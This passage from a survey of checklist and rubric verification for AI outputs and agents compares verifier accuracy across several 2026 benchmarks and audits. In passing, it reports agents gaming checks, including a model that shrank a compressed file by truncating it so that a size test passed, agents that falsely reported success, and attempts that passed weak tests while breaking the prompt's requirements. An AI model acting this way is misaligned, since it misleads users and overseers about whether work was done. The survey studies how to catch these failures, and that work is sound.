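A verifier can work like an agent and search the record for what it needs instead of reading everything. Lù and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar tasks. People recorded themselves doing both tasks in each pair, and the researchers then swapped the instructions. Each recording then showed someone competently doing the wrong task, which is harder to recognize as a failure than an agent crashing or getting stuck.

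One task was to make a logo with a triangular accent using two design programs. In the 115-step recording, the person draws a pentagon instead, then recolors and exports the logo as requested. The exported file looks finished, so the verifier has to compare the shape with the instruction to notice the mistake. A checklist could cover this with a single item, "Does the exported logo have a triangular accent?"

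The verifiers in this study gave only holistic verdicts, so the results are about finding evidence rather than about checklists. These are their balanced accuracies on the 528 harder examples:

| Verifier | Given the whole record | Searching the record | Cost per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | $0.62 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | Self-hosted |
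| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | $0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | $0.09 |

Searching helped GPT-5.5 a lot, although the model opened an average of only 12 screenshots per recording. Qwen did worse with searching. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the method of giving models the whole record, because those models got smaller screenshots, and some got four combined into one image. The software that runs the search also matters, since Qwen's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 51.2% with a different program.

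The verifiers also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.5 with search rejected 90.0% of the failures but accepted only 71.8% of the successes. Qwen with the whole record accepted 93.8% of the successes but rejected only 61.5% of the failures. A developer who wants to keep bad examples out of training data would prefer GPT-5.5, even at $400 for a thousand runs.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's low scores are a reason for caution about *MyPCBench*, which uses a preview version of the same model as its verifier. A model that does little better than chance on near misses could easily overlook a small error in a long run. However, answering one item is easier than judging a whole task, and most failures are probably more obvious than these swapped ones.

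### Inspecting the machine afterwards

A recording of an agent's actions may lack the evidence needed to check the task, so *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier inspect the computer or phone after the agent has stopped. The verifier can take new screenshots, open files and query databases. If the task was to edit a note, a screenshot can show the new text, and the file can show whether the agent saved it.

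Under their rules, one confirmation from stored data is enough to mark an item as met, but two separate checks must contradict an item before it counts as unmet. If the evidence settles neither, the item stays unknown. The task passes when every mandatory item is met and fails when any mandatory item is unmet. Otherwise the verifier abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a single model call that judged the recorded run. They used the benchmarks' official tests as the correct answers and counted abstentions as fails. The columns for accuracy and false passes list the single call first and VeriCUA second.

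| Benchmark | Accuracy | False passes | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% / 90.5% | 15.4% / 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% / 79.5% | 27.9% / 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% / 86.4% | 24.8% / 5.4% | 70% |

The drop in false passes is large, but VeriCUA left 18% to 30% of the runs undecided. Counting those as fails inflates its accuracy on ScienceBoard, because the published error rates imply that about three quarters of the runs there failed. On the ScienceBoard runs it did decide, it was right 91.6% of the time. It also rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent falsely reported success.

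VeriCUA inspects the machine or the recording before it writes its checklist, which seems to break Rosset and colleagues' rule that the checklist should come first. To reduce the risk of fitting the checklist to what the model has seen, Sun and colleagues require a basis in the instruction for every mandatory item. The model should use the earlier inspection only to learn where to look, such as the folder in which an app keeps its notes. The model could still word an item to suit what it found.

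The approach also works on recordings alone, but the advantage is smaller. On the hard part of OSReward, a set of runs labelled by people, VeriCUA reached 70.4%, compared with 65.7% for the best alternative. To check whether VeriCUA won only because it used more computation, Sun and colleagues limited its search and ran a single-call verifier ten times on each run. VeriCUA still led by 68.7% to 58.5%, so looking for new evidence helped more than repeating the same question.

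Inspection requires access to the machine in the state the agent left it, and some results aren't stored there. In the face wash task, Amazon's servers hold the record of the cart and any order. A verifier without access to the account would have to rely on the screenshots.

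## How often the verifier answers an item wrongly

A checklist score can be right even when some of its answers are wrong. Suppose one of the ten hotel reviews is two sentences long and everything else is correct. A verifier that misses the long review and wrongly rejects the summary still gives the correct score of 7/8, although it got two of the eight items wrong.

The same thing can happen across a whole benchmark. Suppose a system meets 80 of 100 items:

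| | Verifier says yes | Verifier says no |
|---|---|---|
| 80 items met | 72 | 8 |
| 20 items unmet | 8 | 12 |

The verifier reports that 80% of items pass, which is correct. But it misses 40% of the real failures, and 40% of the failures it reports aren't real. A developer who used these answers to decide what to fix would often fix the wrong thing. Detecting such errors requires items with known correct answers, which several benchmarks published in 2026 provide.

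### How RubricEval got its labels

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, started with 20,685 items from six benchmarks, including InFoBench and ComplexBench, and collected responses from nine open models. They used other models to find the difficult items and label them:

1. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered each whole checklist. Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which all four agreed.
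2. The same models answered the remaining items one at a time and gave reasons. If all four now agreed, the item went into the easy subset with their answer as its label. This gave 2,034 items.
3. For items still in dispute, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own answers. If these two agreed, the item went into the hard subset, which has 1,452 items. Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

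The resulting 3,486 cases are much harder than ordinary checklist items. The hard subset is about 7% of the original pool. When two people labelled a sample of 160 cases, their answers matched 85% of the labels. Most of the doubtful labels are probably in the hard subset, because unanimous answers matched people's answers 96.6% of the time in an earlier test.

These are some of the balanced accuracies on the hard subset, where guessing would score 50%.

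| Verifier | Score | Part in building the subset |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% | Helped set the labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | Helped set the labels |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | One of the four that disagreed |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | One of the four that disagreed |

The way the hard items were chosen and labeled affects this ranking. At least one of the four original models had to be wrong about each item, which lowers their scores, and o3 had an advantage because it helped set the labels. Gemini 3 Pro's 83% is the most informative of the high scores. With labels this uncertain, even a perfect verifier would score well below 100%.

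Many published benchmarks use GPT-4o as their verifier, but its 55.97% is barely better than guessing. It scored 84.4% on the easy subset. Both subsets leave out the items on which the four models agreed, so neither figure measures its accuracy on a typical checklist.

### Which items fail most

Pan and colleagues sorted the items into 13 kinds and measured the accuracy of four verifiers (GPT-4o, o3-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B) on each kind. The table shows some of the kinds, from the lowest average accuracy to the highest.

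| Kind of item | Example | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Did the model replace every instance of a phrase? | 74.7% | 66–87% |
| Role | Does the response sound like a shy 11-year-old? | 75.6% | 71–82% |
| Topic | Are four of the questions about Greek mythology? | 76.9% | 73–84% |
| Format | Is the text a travelogue video script? | 78.4% | 67–86% |
| Quantity | Does each explanation cite at least three clues? | 80.6% | 69–89% |
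| Order | Is the list sorted by publication date? | 81.3% | 61–95% |

The averages are close together, and the choice of verifier often matters more than the kind of item. GPT-4o correctly judged 61% of the items about order, while gpt-oss-120b correctly judged 95%. Items about a role were difficult for all four verifiers, probably because people would also disagree about, for example, how a shy 11-year-old sounds.

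### Verifiers miss unmet items

Most items on a typical checklist are met, so a verifier can look accurate by answering "yes" too often. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 items from InFoBench and ComplexBench, and they labelled 555 "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". A verifier that always answered "yes" would be right on 85.0% of these items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the seven models tested, was right on 85.8%, and GPT-5.2 on only 77.5% to 80.9%.

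This doesn't make the models useless, because always answering "yes" would never find a failure. A better measure is the F1 score, which for unmet items combines the share that the verifier finds with the share of its "no" answers that are right. When Lee, Koh and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the three labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.64, compared with 0.31 for always answering "yes". Most verifiers labelled a partly met item "yes" more often than "partial". On an ordinary checklist, where a partly met item should get a "no", these errors would be false passes.

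*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who hadn't helped to set the labels. On met items, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.91 and people 0.92. Both were worse at detecting violations, scoring 0.68 and 0.74 on unmet items, and GPT-5.1 scored only 0.61.

The best results for 2026 models come from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for which people labelled 2,458 items about research reports and the trajectories of coding agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, about the same as individual human annotators (94.5%). On the coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and people 90.5%. However, Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and real checklists would contain such items.

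### Random and systematic errors

A verifier makes a random error when it would usually answer an item correctly but gets it wrong this time. Asking several times and taking a majority vote reduces these errors. The verifier repeats a systematic error every time, for example because it reads "at least three clues" too loosely.

Suppose a verifier is right 95% of the time on each of 90 items and 10% of the time on each of 10 harder ones. With one answer per item, it gets 86.5 right on average. If it takes the majority of five answers per item, it gets almost all of the 90 right and almost none of the 10, for a total of about 90. More votes can't raise the total much, and voting makes the verifier more consistently wrong on the 10 harder items.

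Real verifiers show the same pattern. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from voting came from the first three to five votes. In *IF-RewardBench*, five votes raised the correlation between GLM-4.6's ranking of responses and the human ranking from 0.42 to 0.48, and nine votes did no better.

Lee, Koh and colleagues measured how often answers changed when they repeated a question, when they reordered or reformatted the prompt, and when they reworded or rearranged the response without changing the correct labels. They repeated questions at a setting that makes answers more random, and ran the other two tests at the most predictable setting.

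| Verifier | Correct answers | Changed when repeated | Changed with new prompt | Changed with reworded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 82.2% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 85.3% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

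Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always gave the same answer when asked about an item again, yet it was wrong on about 18% of the items. Most of its errors must therefore be systematic, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers would hardly help.

For both Claude models in the table, changing the prompt altered more answers than repeating the same prompt did, except for Haiku with reasoning. Repeating one prompt can't expose errors that depend on the prompt. When a new prompt changed whether an answer was correct, it was often about as likely to fix an error as to cause one, so a vote across several versions of the prompt might remove some errors that repetition can't.

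Using several models could also help if they make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding trajectories. On the coding items, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

Still, those overlaps are higher than chance. If they are shares of all the items that either model in a pair got wrong, independent errors at these rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a stronger connection when it compared language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On graded criteria, three language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, compared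 with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The median verdict of several models never clearly beat the best single model. As the earlier calculations with correlated errors suggest, an extra model helps less than it would if its errors were independent.

Verifiers can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics without using human labels made the models agree more with one another but no more with people. Only a comparison with human labels or an exact check can expose an error that all the verifiers share.

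### One item at a time or the whole list

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a verifier should answer each item in a separate call or the whole checklist at once, and whether it should explain its reasoning before each answer. These are balanced accuracies on a sample from both subsets:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, no reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
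| One at a time, no reasoning | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One at a time, with reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Reasoning added about 7 to 9 points, and using a separate call for each item added about 7 to 12. Doing both also made verifiers agree more. On one set of responses, GPT-4o marked 80% of the items as met and GPT-5.1 marked only 55% when they answered the whole list at once without reasoning. With separate calls and reasoning, three verifiers marked between 62% and 74% as met.

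Pan and colleagues probably overestimate the advantage of checking each item in a separate call, because they kept only items on which four models had disagreed when given the whole list. They classed an item as easy if the same models agreed when given that item alone. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its own separate answers helped determine which answers counted as correct. With reasoning, it scored 95.7% on the easy items when given them one at a time and 79.8% when given the whole list. On the hard items, the difference was smaller, at 63.2% versus 59.0%.

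Other studies found smaller differences or the opposite result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two methods in 27 combinations of model and dataset, using three fast models from 2026. The methods were about equally accurate in 16 combinations, and the comparison was unclear in seven. The whole-list method was clearly more accurate in two of the remaining four and clearly less accurate in the other two.

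Asking a verifier several questions at once can make it less accurate when the output is long. Peng and colleagues found that it made little difference for research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For coding trajectories, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every verifier they tested became less accurate with four or five items per call, often by more than ten points. A verifier that answers several items at once has more to search for in a long record.

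Reasoning helps more consistently. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised each model's average F1 score. But it also made three of the four change their answers more often when the same question was repeated.

### A verifier trained for the task

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025; appeared at ACL 2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter models for *IF-CRITIC*. One writes the checklist, and the other answers all its items in a single call, giving an explanation and a verdict for each. People inspected 1,000 test samples from the checklist-writing model and judged 99.3% of the items and 97.5% of the complete lists correct.

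To train the verifier, Wen, Niu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write five critiques of each response. They then filtered them item by item:

- Two other models checked whether each explanation was correct and matched its verdict. This removed 11.3% of the data.
- For items about length, a model extracted the relevant passage, a program measured it, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique.
- The majority verdict became the label, and items with less than 75% agreement were dropped.
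- Of the explanations that supported the majority verdict, the one most similar to the others was kept.

In a sample of 353 items, people judged 96.0% of the final verdicts correct. Without the program, the trained verifier's F1 score, averaged over met and unmet items, fell from about 0.87 to 0.82.

After an initial round of training on these critiques, the verifier wrote new ones. When a new critique contained a wrong verdict, Wen, Niu and colleagues made a copy, replaced only the faulty parts, and trained the verifier to prefer the copy. If the verifier had judged seven hotel items correctly but missed that the review was too long, the two versions would differ only on the length item, so it would learn from the one verdict that needed to change. Training on ordinary pairs of complete critiques was no better than skipping this stage.

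The verifier performed better when it was given the whole checklist, even though the comparisons focused on single items. A version trained to judge items separately had an average F1 score of about 0.84.

The finished verifier averaged 0.866 across four test sets, compared with 0.857 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.849 for o4-mini and 0.794 for GPT-4.1, each with its better prompting method. But one test set came from the team's own data, with checklists from their own generator. Without that set, Gemini 3 Pro leads slightly, 0.871 to 0.865. Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini also outperformed the verifier on the set whose labels came from code. The result is still impressive for a small model, and it suggests that specialized training can replace much of the computation that a large verifier needs.

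### What greater accuracy costs

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because with either method most of the cost was for the text the models wrote about each item. The texts being judged were short, though. Separate calls help the most on long trajectories, but they also cost the most there because every call repeats the record.

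Repeated sampling is more expensive. If separate calls cost 1.8 times as much as one call for the whole list, taking five votes on each item costs about nine times as much as that one call. Asking twice and collecting more votes only when the answers differ would save money. Both methods would miss systematic errors.

A specialized verifier shifts much of the computation from scoring to training. Wen, Niu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, took about 13 times as long as their own verifier to score responses for one training method.

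Program checks take almost no compute to run once someone has written them, and they make no random errors, so they should come first for any item they can settle. A model can still help by finding the passage to count, as in *IF-CRITIC*, but if it picks the wrong passage, the result will be wrong even though the program counts correctly.

For the remaining items, it is sensible to start by checking the whole list in one call, with reasoning, if the texts are short. Long trajectories justify separate calls. Before using more than three to five votes, it is better to have people label a few hundred items, including plenty of unmet ones, because only labels can show which errors voting will not remove.

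## Requirements the list leaves out

A verifier can answer every checklist question correctly and still pass a bad response if no question covers what went wrong. To find out how much checklists miss, researchers have compared generated lists with expert-written ones and built tasks around things users expect but don't say.

### Three kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a requirement that is stated in the instruction but missing from the list. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of instruction following in six languages, shows its annotators an instruction that begins "As a journalist covering border news" and asks whether the US border is open to Canada. A list that only checks for this information is incomplete, because it has no item about the journalist's perspective. Treating that perspective as a requirement still takes some interpretation, since the user could be describing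 their own job.

Other requirements never appear in the instruction. *RubricBench* gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

People may notice some requirements only after seeing a response that breaks them. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, describes a programming task whose official tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. In one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro made its file small enough by cutting off the end, which ruined it. A test that decompresses the file is easy to write, but harder to think of before seeing this trick.

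### Literal or inferred items

Designers have to decide how far a checklist may go beyond the words of the instruction. Li and colleagues tell GPT-4o to extract only the requirements that the instruction states explicitly. For the question "What color goes best with teal?", their guidelines exclude an item on whether the response explains its choice.

Two annotators checked the lists for 60 instructions and judged 99.8% of the items explicit and 56 of the 60 lists (93.3%) complete. A list only had to cover everything the instruction stated to count as complete, so a list for the walking tour could pass without mentioning rest breaks.

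One prompt tested in *RubricBench* asks for implicit requirements and pitfalls to avoid. Its worked example is a request for five concise points about the benefits of hydration, in a professional tone and without brand names. One of the pitfalls is discussing "unrelated topics" such as nutrition or exercise, which the user never mentioned. A response could therefore lose credit for saying that water helps people exercise, even though that is one of the benefits of hydration.

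The better choice depends on what the list is for. *DecIF* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses lists to filter training data, keeping a response only if it gets a "yes" on every item. For the instruction to write a four-line poem about spring, it gives two questions, one about the number of lines and one about the topic. If a list omits something important, bad responses enter the training data. An invented item only removes some good responses, which a model can easily replace, although the data could become less varied.

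In a benchmark, an invented item can change which system wins. One compromise is to label the inferred items and report their score separately, so readers can see how much of the result depends on them.

### Generated lists compared with human ones

The *RubricBench* team collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote a list without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the items on which the annotators agreed. Most of the merged lists had four to six items.

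The team used these lists to measure recall, the share of human items that a generated list also contains. A model decided which items matched. A generated item matched a human one only if it accepted and rejected essentially the same responses, so broader or vaguer questions didn't count.

| Method | Items per list | Human items recovered | Generated items without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
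| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even the best method missed almost half of the human items. The team suggests that CheckEval did best because people write its starting criteria.

The strict matching makes the generated lists look somewhat worse than they are. Suppose one item on the human-written list is whether there are ten reviews from ten different customers, and the generated list splits this into two questions. Neither question matches the item alone, and the rules forbid combining them, so the table would record one missed item and two unmatched ones. People also disagreed with the matching model's results on about a fifth of the 200 items they checked.

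A more practical test is whether the generated lists lead to the right choice between two responses. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Evaluator | No list | Generated list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| People, on 100 of the pairs | not tested | 61.0% | 92.0% |

The people in the last row used lists generated by Gemini and did little better than guessing, so a weak verifier can't explain the gap. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary responses, because the team chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted.

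Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many lists it sampled, but it reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen items from the human list. The human items evidently covered more important requirements.

### When the request can't or shouldn't be met

In one pair, the user wanted Java code that would convert queries from SQL, a common database language, into MongoDB's format and "handle all the cases". Handling every case isn't realistic. The human-written list checked whether the response admitted this, said which queries it supported and implemented those. The generated list required handling all the cases, as well as a software library and a design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned.

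The first response claimed to convert all queries but could convert only some, and it passed the generated checklist. The second said that full conversion was infeasible and offered code for a limited set of queries. People preferred the second response, but it failed the checklist because it was incomplete. A strictly literal checklist would have given the same wrong result, because the instruction includes the word "all".

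Harmful requests cause a similar problem. When a model should refuse, a generated list often requires the response to supply the content the user wanted. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly only 25.3% of the time with lists from the OpenRubric method, and 91.3% of the time with human lists. Someone who used the generated lists to choose a model would therefore tend to favor models that comply with harmful requests.

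### Items that a model wrote but didn't select

Sometimes a model generates the right item, but it doesn't reach the final list. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studies lists for due diligence, the review of contracts and other documents before a business deal. Many of the requirements come from those documents. For example, one expert item requires the summary to give a total contract value of $43.2 million.

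GPT-5.6 searched for possible items in several ways. It wrote some freely and found others by going through the contracts provision by provision, following people and companies across documents, and working from stated facts. It also went back to earlier items to add missing details. On four test tasks, this produced between 336 and 478 candidates per task, and the candidates together covered 87.6% of the experts' items.

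Few reviewers would want to use 400 questions, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidates and kept the top ones. They also made a selection with access to the expert list, to find out how good a selection from the same candidates could be.

| Items kept | Coverage with the ranking | Coverage when the expert list guides the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
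| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 items, 52.7% of the experts' requirements were among the candidates but didn't make the list.

Much of this may be due to the ranking method, which favors candidates that closely resemble five others. If six candidates are all about the contract value, they all rank highly and take up six places. Selecting for variety would probably cover more, and Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest this as future work. Lists produced by a single ordinary request to the same model covered about 78% of the expert items, far more than the 60 selected candidates did. How much this weakens the paper's conclusion depends on how long those lists were.

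The coverage figures are also uncertain because GPT-5.6 both wrote the candidates and judged the matches, and no person checked its judgements. On one of the tasks used to develop the method, stricter matching gave coverage of 76.3%. None of these figures are comparable with the 53.8% in *RubricBench*, which used much stricter matching and far shorter lists.

In both studies, generating more output with the same methods wasn't enough. Each new way of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while extra output from the existing searches added at most 1.5 points.

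### Two ways to fill the gaps

A model can learn what experts care about from lists they wrote for similar requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench. For each health question, the system finds the 20 most similar questions in a separate part of the benchmark and shows the model the lists physicians wrote for them.

The share of physicians' items that the generated list missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the share of generated items without a match fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. The lists also became more repetitive. These percentages depend heavily on the definition of a match. An item counts as covered if its similarity to a generated item is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dhole and Agichtein report that with a threshold of 0.1, the retrieval method missed only 2.4% of the physicians' items.

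The lists' scores are more informative. Scores from lists written without examples had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' lists. This rose to 0.47 when the model was given lists for random questions as examples, and to 0.50 when it was given lists for similar questions. It reached 0.55 when the model was given the similar lists and wrote its own without reasoning first. Choosing similar questions instead of random ones therefore helped only about as much as providing examples in the first place.

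Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, look for gaps more directly. They start with five drafts and keep the one that best separates the responses of a strong model from those of a weak one. They then add items in four steps:

- They take useful items from the four rejected drafts.
- They split the prompt into its requirements and add any that the list lacks.
- A model writes deliberately weak responses that the list might not catch. A reviewer who sees only the task and one of these responses points out defects, which become new items.
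- A model writes a response that satisfies the whole list, and a reviewer points out what is still missing.

The reviewer is also a model. The last three steps correspond roughly to the three kinds of gap, although the last two overlap. A pruning step then removes items that weak or evasive responses can satisfy, and items that the weak model satisfies clearly more often than the strong one.

The table shows the average correlation, across four benchmarks, between scores from each version of the list and scores from expert lists.

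| Version of the list | Rank correlation | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding items from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| After checking the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After writing weak responses | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After writing a response that satisfies the list | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Checking the prompt added less than one item on average and didn't improve the correlation, which suggests that the drafts already contained most of the stated requirements. This agrees with the audit in *XIFBench*. The largest gain came from the weak responses, so seeing failures may be the best way to discover what a list lacks. However, Tkachenko and colleagues always ran the steps in the same order, so an earlier step may have produced some of the gain that a later one would otherwise have produced.

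A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. That is still low enough for the generated and expert lists to rank many responses differently, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the lists.

If a strong model tends to overlook a requirement that a weak model gets right, the pruning step wrongly treats the item as misleading and removes it.

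### Are human lists the right standard?

All of these audits treat the human list as correct. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge that such lists record practitioners' judgement rather than a single correct answer, and good evidence supports this.

*RubricBench* dropped items that only one of the two annotators considered important. If a model later proposes one of these items, it counts as unmatched, which the paper calls a hallucination. By this measure, 54% to 76% of generated items are hallucinations. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each item was, it put only 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human items in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most unmatched items are therefore probably reasonable questions that the human list omitted, repeated or worded differently.

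Expert lists can also contradict themselves. One HealthBench question comes from a person in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' list awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help if labor is prolonged, but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Physicians' own responses don't necessarily meet the lists' requirements. When a small model scored them, they earned an average of 37% of the available points. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry part of another benchmark from their tests because its experts had written vague items and applied inconsistent rules about numerical precision.

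These problems make the recall figures hard to interpret, so a recall of 53.8% doesn't mean that the generated list missed 46.2% of what users wanted. But the problems don't explain why people chose the better response 92% of the time with human lists and 61% with generated ones. The annotators wrote the human lists without seeing the responses, so they couldn't have tailored them to the preferred one. The generated lists do lack something important, at least on difficult pairs, even though other experts would have written different lists.

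### Tasks built around unstated wishes

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet expectations that the user didn't mention. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone and fall into four categories. The last column gives the highest share of scenarios that any of the 16 models passed.

| Category | Scenarios | Example of a request | Unstated expectation | Best pass rate |
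|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Let emergency contacts through | 51.4% |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup | 50.0% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward a project email thread to a new vendor | Remove internal comments about pricing | 47.8% |
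| Accessibility | 33 | Help set up a video call (for a user with impaired vision) | Turn on high contrast, larger text and voice guidance | 48.5% |

A model writes each scenario as a text file that describes a phone's apps, settings and hidden rules. Another model attempts the task, and if it succeeds, the first model makes the scenario harder. People then revise the scenario, and two experts check that the agent could discover the requirements and that most users would share them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter keep a scenario only if at least one leading model passes it completely and at least one other scores 70% or less.

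During the test, Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone and reports what each action does, without access to the checklist. GPT-5.2 then answers the checklist items, most of which refer to a specific setting or action.

In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone plays different sound in each ear and is set to be much louder on the right. The checklist has four items:

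1. Are the colleague's AirPods connected?
2. Is mono audio on, so that both earbuds play everything?
3. Is the volume balanced between the two sides?
4. Is the podcast still playing through those AirPods?

An agent that only connects the AirPods meets the first and last items and gets a partial-credit score of 0.5. It would get full marks on a literal checklist that covered only the connection.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every item in 48.3% of the scenarios, compared with 39.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 38.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.9% for the small model Gemma 3n E4B. Partial-credit scores were much higher, at 72.7% for GPT-5.2-pro and 37.8% for Gemma. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often acted without looking around first, missed related settings or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary.

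These figures don't show how often agents fail on everyday requests, because the process selected for scenarios that leading models found difficult. Some of the tested models had also helped with the selection. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The scenarios still show that a checklist can test for unstated wishes when someone decides in advance what they are. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their views shaped these decisions, and that users from other cultures or age groups may expect different things.

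### Faulty tests and unclear prompts

When an agent omits something that nobody tested, either the agent or the instruction may be at fault. Yao and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing three sets of behavior: what the official tests check, what the prompt requires, and what the benchmark's reference solution does. They assume each set contains the one before it.

If the prompt requires a behavior that the tests don't check, the tests are insufficient, and an attempt that lacks the behavior should fail. If the prompt only vaguely implies the behavior, the problem is the prompt. One prompt specified a program that could write its output to a named file. The reference solution also handled file names containing a colon, but many attempts didn't. Since the prompt didn't make this requirement clear, Yao and colleagues recommend clarifying the prompt rather than failing those attempts.

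In the audit, an agent first splits the prompt into a checklist of testable requirements. For each requirement, it records whether the official tests cover it and whether the attempt meets it. It then writes new tests for the problems it suspects. A new test counts against an attempt only if the reference solution passes it, the attempt fails it, and a second agent confirms from the prompt that the user asked for the behavior being tested.

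Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, and 34.4% of them broke a requirement in the prompt. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share of passing attempts that broke a requirement was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified but 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written by hand to avoid this kind of weakness. The audit was meant to exclude behavior that the prompt left unclear, so the share of attempts that lacked some untested behavior was probably higher.

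They also tested whether a model could have predicted these failures. On three of the benchmarks, tests that a model wrote before seeing any attempts caught only 13.4% of the faulty attempts that the full audit had found. When the model also audited up to three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, the figure rose to 72.4%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that some requirements become visible only after a failure, because the second method rejected 63.6% of all attempts. Rejecting that many at random would have caught the same share of the faulty ones. Only about half of its rejections matched the full audit, compared with 43% expected by chance. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear prompts, because one test of an ambiguous behavior can reject many attempts at the same task. The full audit may also have missed some real faults.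 Whatever the cause, the methods' results differ so much on which attempts are faulty that the 34.4% is only a rough estimate.

### Asking the user

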